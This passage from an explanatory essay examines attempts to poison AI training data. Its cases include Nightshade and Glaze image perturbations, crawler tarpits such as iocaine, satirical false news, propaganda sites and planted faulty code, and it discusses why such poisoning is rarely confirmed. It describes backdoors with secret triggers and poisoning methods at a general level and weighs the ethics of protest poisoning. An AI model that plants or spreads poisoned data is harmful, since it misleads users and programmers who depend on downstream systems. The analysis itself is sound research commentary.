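Most of the faulty code passed a public filter in a test by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, but nobody has reported a model that writes worse code because of it. Unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger, faulty code has to compete with a large amount of working code on the same subjects. It might do more damage in a rare programming language.

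Others feed crawlers bad data because they want them to leave their websites alone. Crawlers sometimes send a website so many requests that they nearly knock it offline. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds them generated nonsense, in the hope that collecting text from the web will stop being worthwhile. The program can achieve this without changing any model's behavior if it wastes enough of the crawlers' time or forces companies to spend more on filtering.

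Artists can use tools that alter a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. Two of these, Glaze and Nightshade, were developed at the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to spoil the picture as training data, so that a model might, for example, learn to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) cites research which concluded that such protections give artists a false sense of security. Enlarging or shrinking a picture can weaken them. The artist also has to choose one protection before publishing, and a copier can then try one method after another to remove it.

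That criticism is about imitating a particular artist, so it applies more directly to Glaze than to Nightshade. Nightshade probably has the same limit as Poison Fountain. A few hundred altered pictures might matter for an unusual subject but make no difference for a common one such as dogs. Wilkowski also doubts that such tools can change the industry, since every artist has to know about and use them, and developers can adapt. He does not report that Nightshade has damaged any commercial model.

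The protesters defend poisoning by arguing that AI companies took people's work without permission and that legal remedies are slow or useless. Poison Fountain's anonymous source argued that regulation can't stop a technology that is already available worldwide. Wilkowski describes an article in *The Conversation* that presents poisoning as civil disobedience, in the tradition of strikes and boycotts, and compares it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Parks broke an unjust rule openly and bore the consequences herself, whereas a poisoner usually acts in secret, and the consequences fall on whoever uses the system.

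TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains the objection about harm to others in more detail. Large AI companies filter their data, so the damage may fall on smaller systems in hospitals, banks or government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. Even in a large model, a planted bug would hurt programmers who had nothing to do with collecting the data. These harms are hypothetical so far, but the DuckDuckGo case shows the problem on a small scale, since it misled users who wanted to know whether the president was alive.

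Giving nonsense only to uninvited crawlers is easier to defend than posting false news in public, because human visitors never see the nonsense and a company can avoid it by not crawling the site. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. That is a reasonable judgment about human readers, who will recognize a 205-year-old vice president as a joke. It is much less reassuring about software that extracts one sentence without the satirical context.

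### Why confirmed cases are hard to find

None of these cases establishes that text planted by an outsider changed a widely used language model in training. To confirm that, an investigator would have to show that the text was in the training set, that the model repeats the falsehood without retrieving it, and that a model trained without the text does not. Experimenters can do this easily because they plant the text themselves and train a clean model for comparison. Independent investigators can rarely show even that the text was in the training set, since few developers publish as much about their data as Bergmanis and colleagues. A company that found poison in its data would have little reason to announce it, and revealing which filter caught it might help attackers improve.

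Tracing a chatbot's output to a poisoning attempt is difficult even with access to the training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, ostensibly run by an American think tank, that published a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built it with money from the Israeli government, according to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute. The apparent aim was to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. But many people sincerely make such arguments online, so a chatbot that repeats them might have learned them elsewhere. Once text has become training data, the link to its source is gone. The Pravda network creates the same difficulty by republishing other people's articles, because a model could have learned a claim from the original.

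Attacks on retrieval are much easier to report than attacks on pretraining data. A false answer from a poisoned page can appear within days, often with a link to the page, and anyone can take a screenshot. The effect of poisoned pretraining data would appear only when the next model came out, perhaps many months later, with no link to the source. Failed attempts are reported even less often, because a filter that deletes a poisoned page leaves nothing for the public to notice. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to how often people try to poison training data or how often they succeed.

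The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against attacks whose success would be easy to notice. Suppose k attacks have succeeded, and each had a probability q of being confirmed. The chance that none was confirmed is (1 − q)^k. If q is 5%, as it might be for a backdoor with a secret trigger, 13 successes would still leave about an even chance of no confirmed case. If q is 90%, as it might be for poison that made a popular chatbot talk nonsense to everyone, the chance that even two successes would both go unconfirmed is 1%. The record is therefore good evidence that nobody has ruined a major chatbot this way, but weak evidence about narrow or hidden changes. It also doesn't show that models can resist a determined attacker, since most of the known attempts come from protesters and propagandists, who had no particular trigger in mind.

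The rabies story may provide an accidental test of whether a model learned it in training. A model that finished training before June 2026 can't have been trained on it. If a later model recounts the story with web search switched off, it must have learned it in training. However, it may well have learned the story as a hoax, because by then journalists had written about the false answer, and their articles are on the web too.
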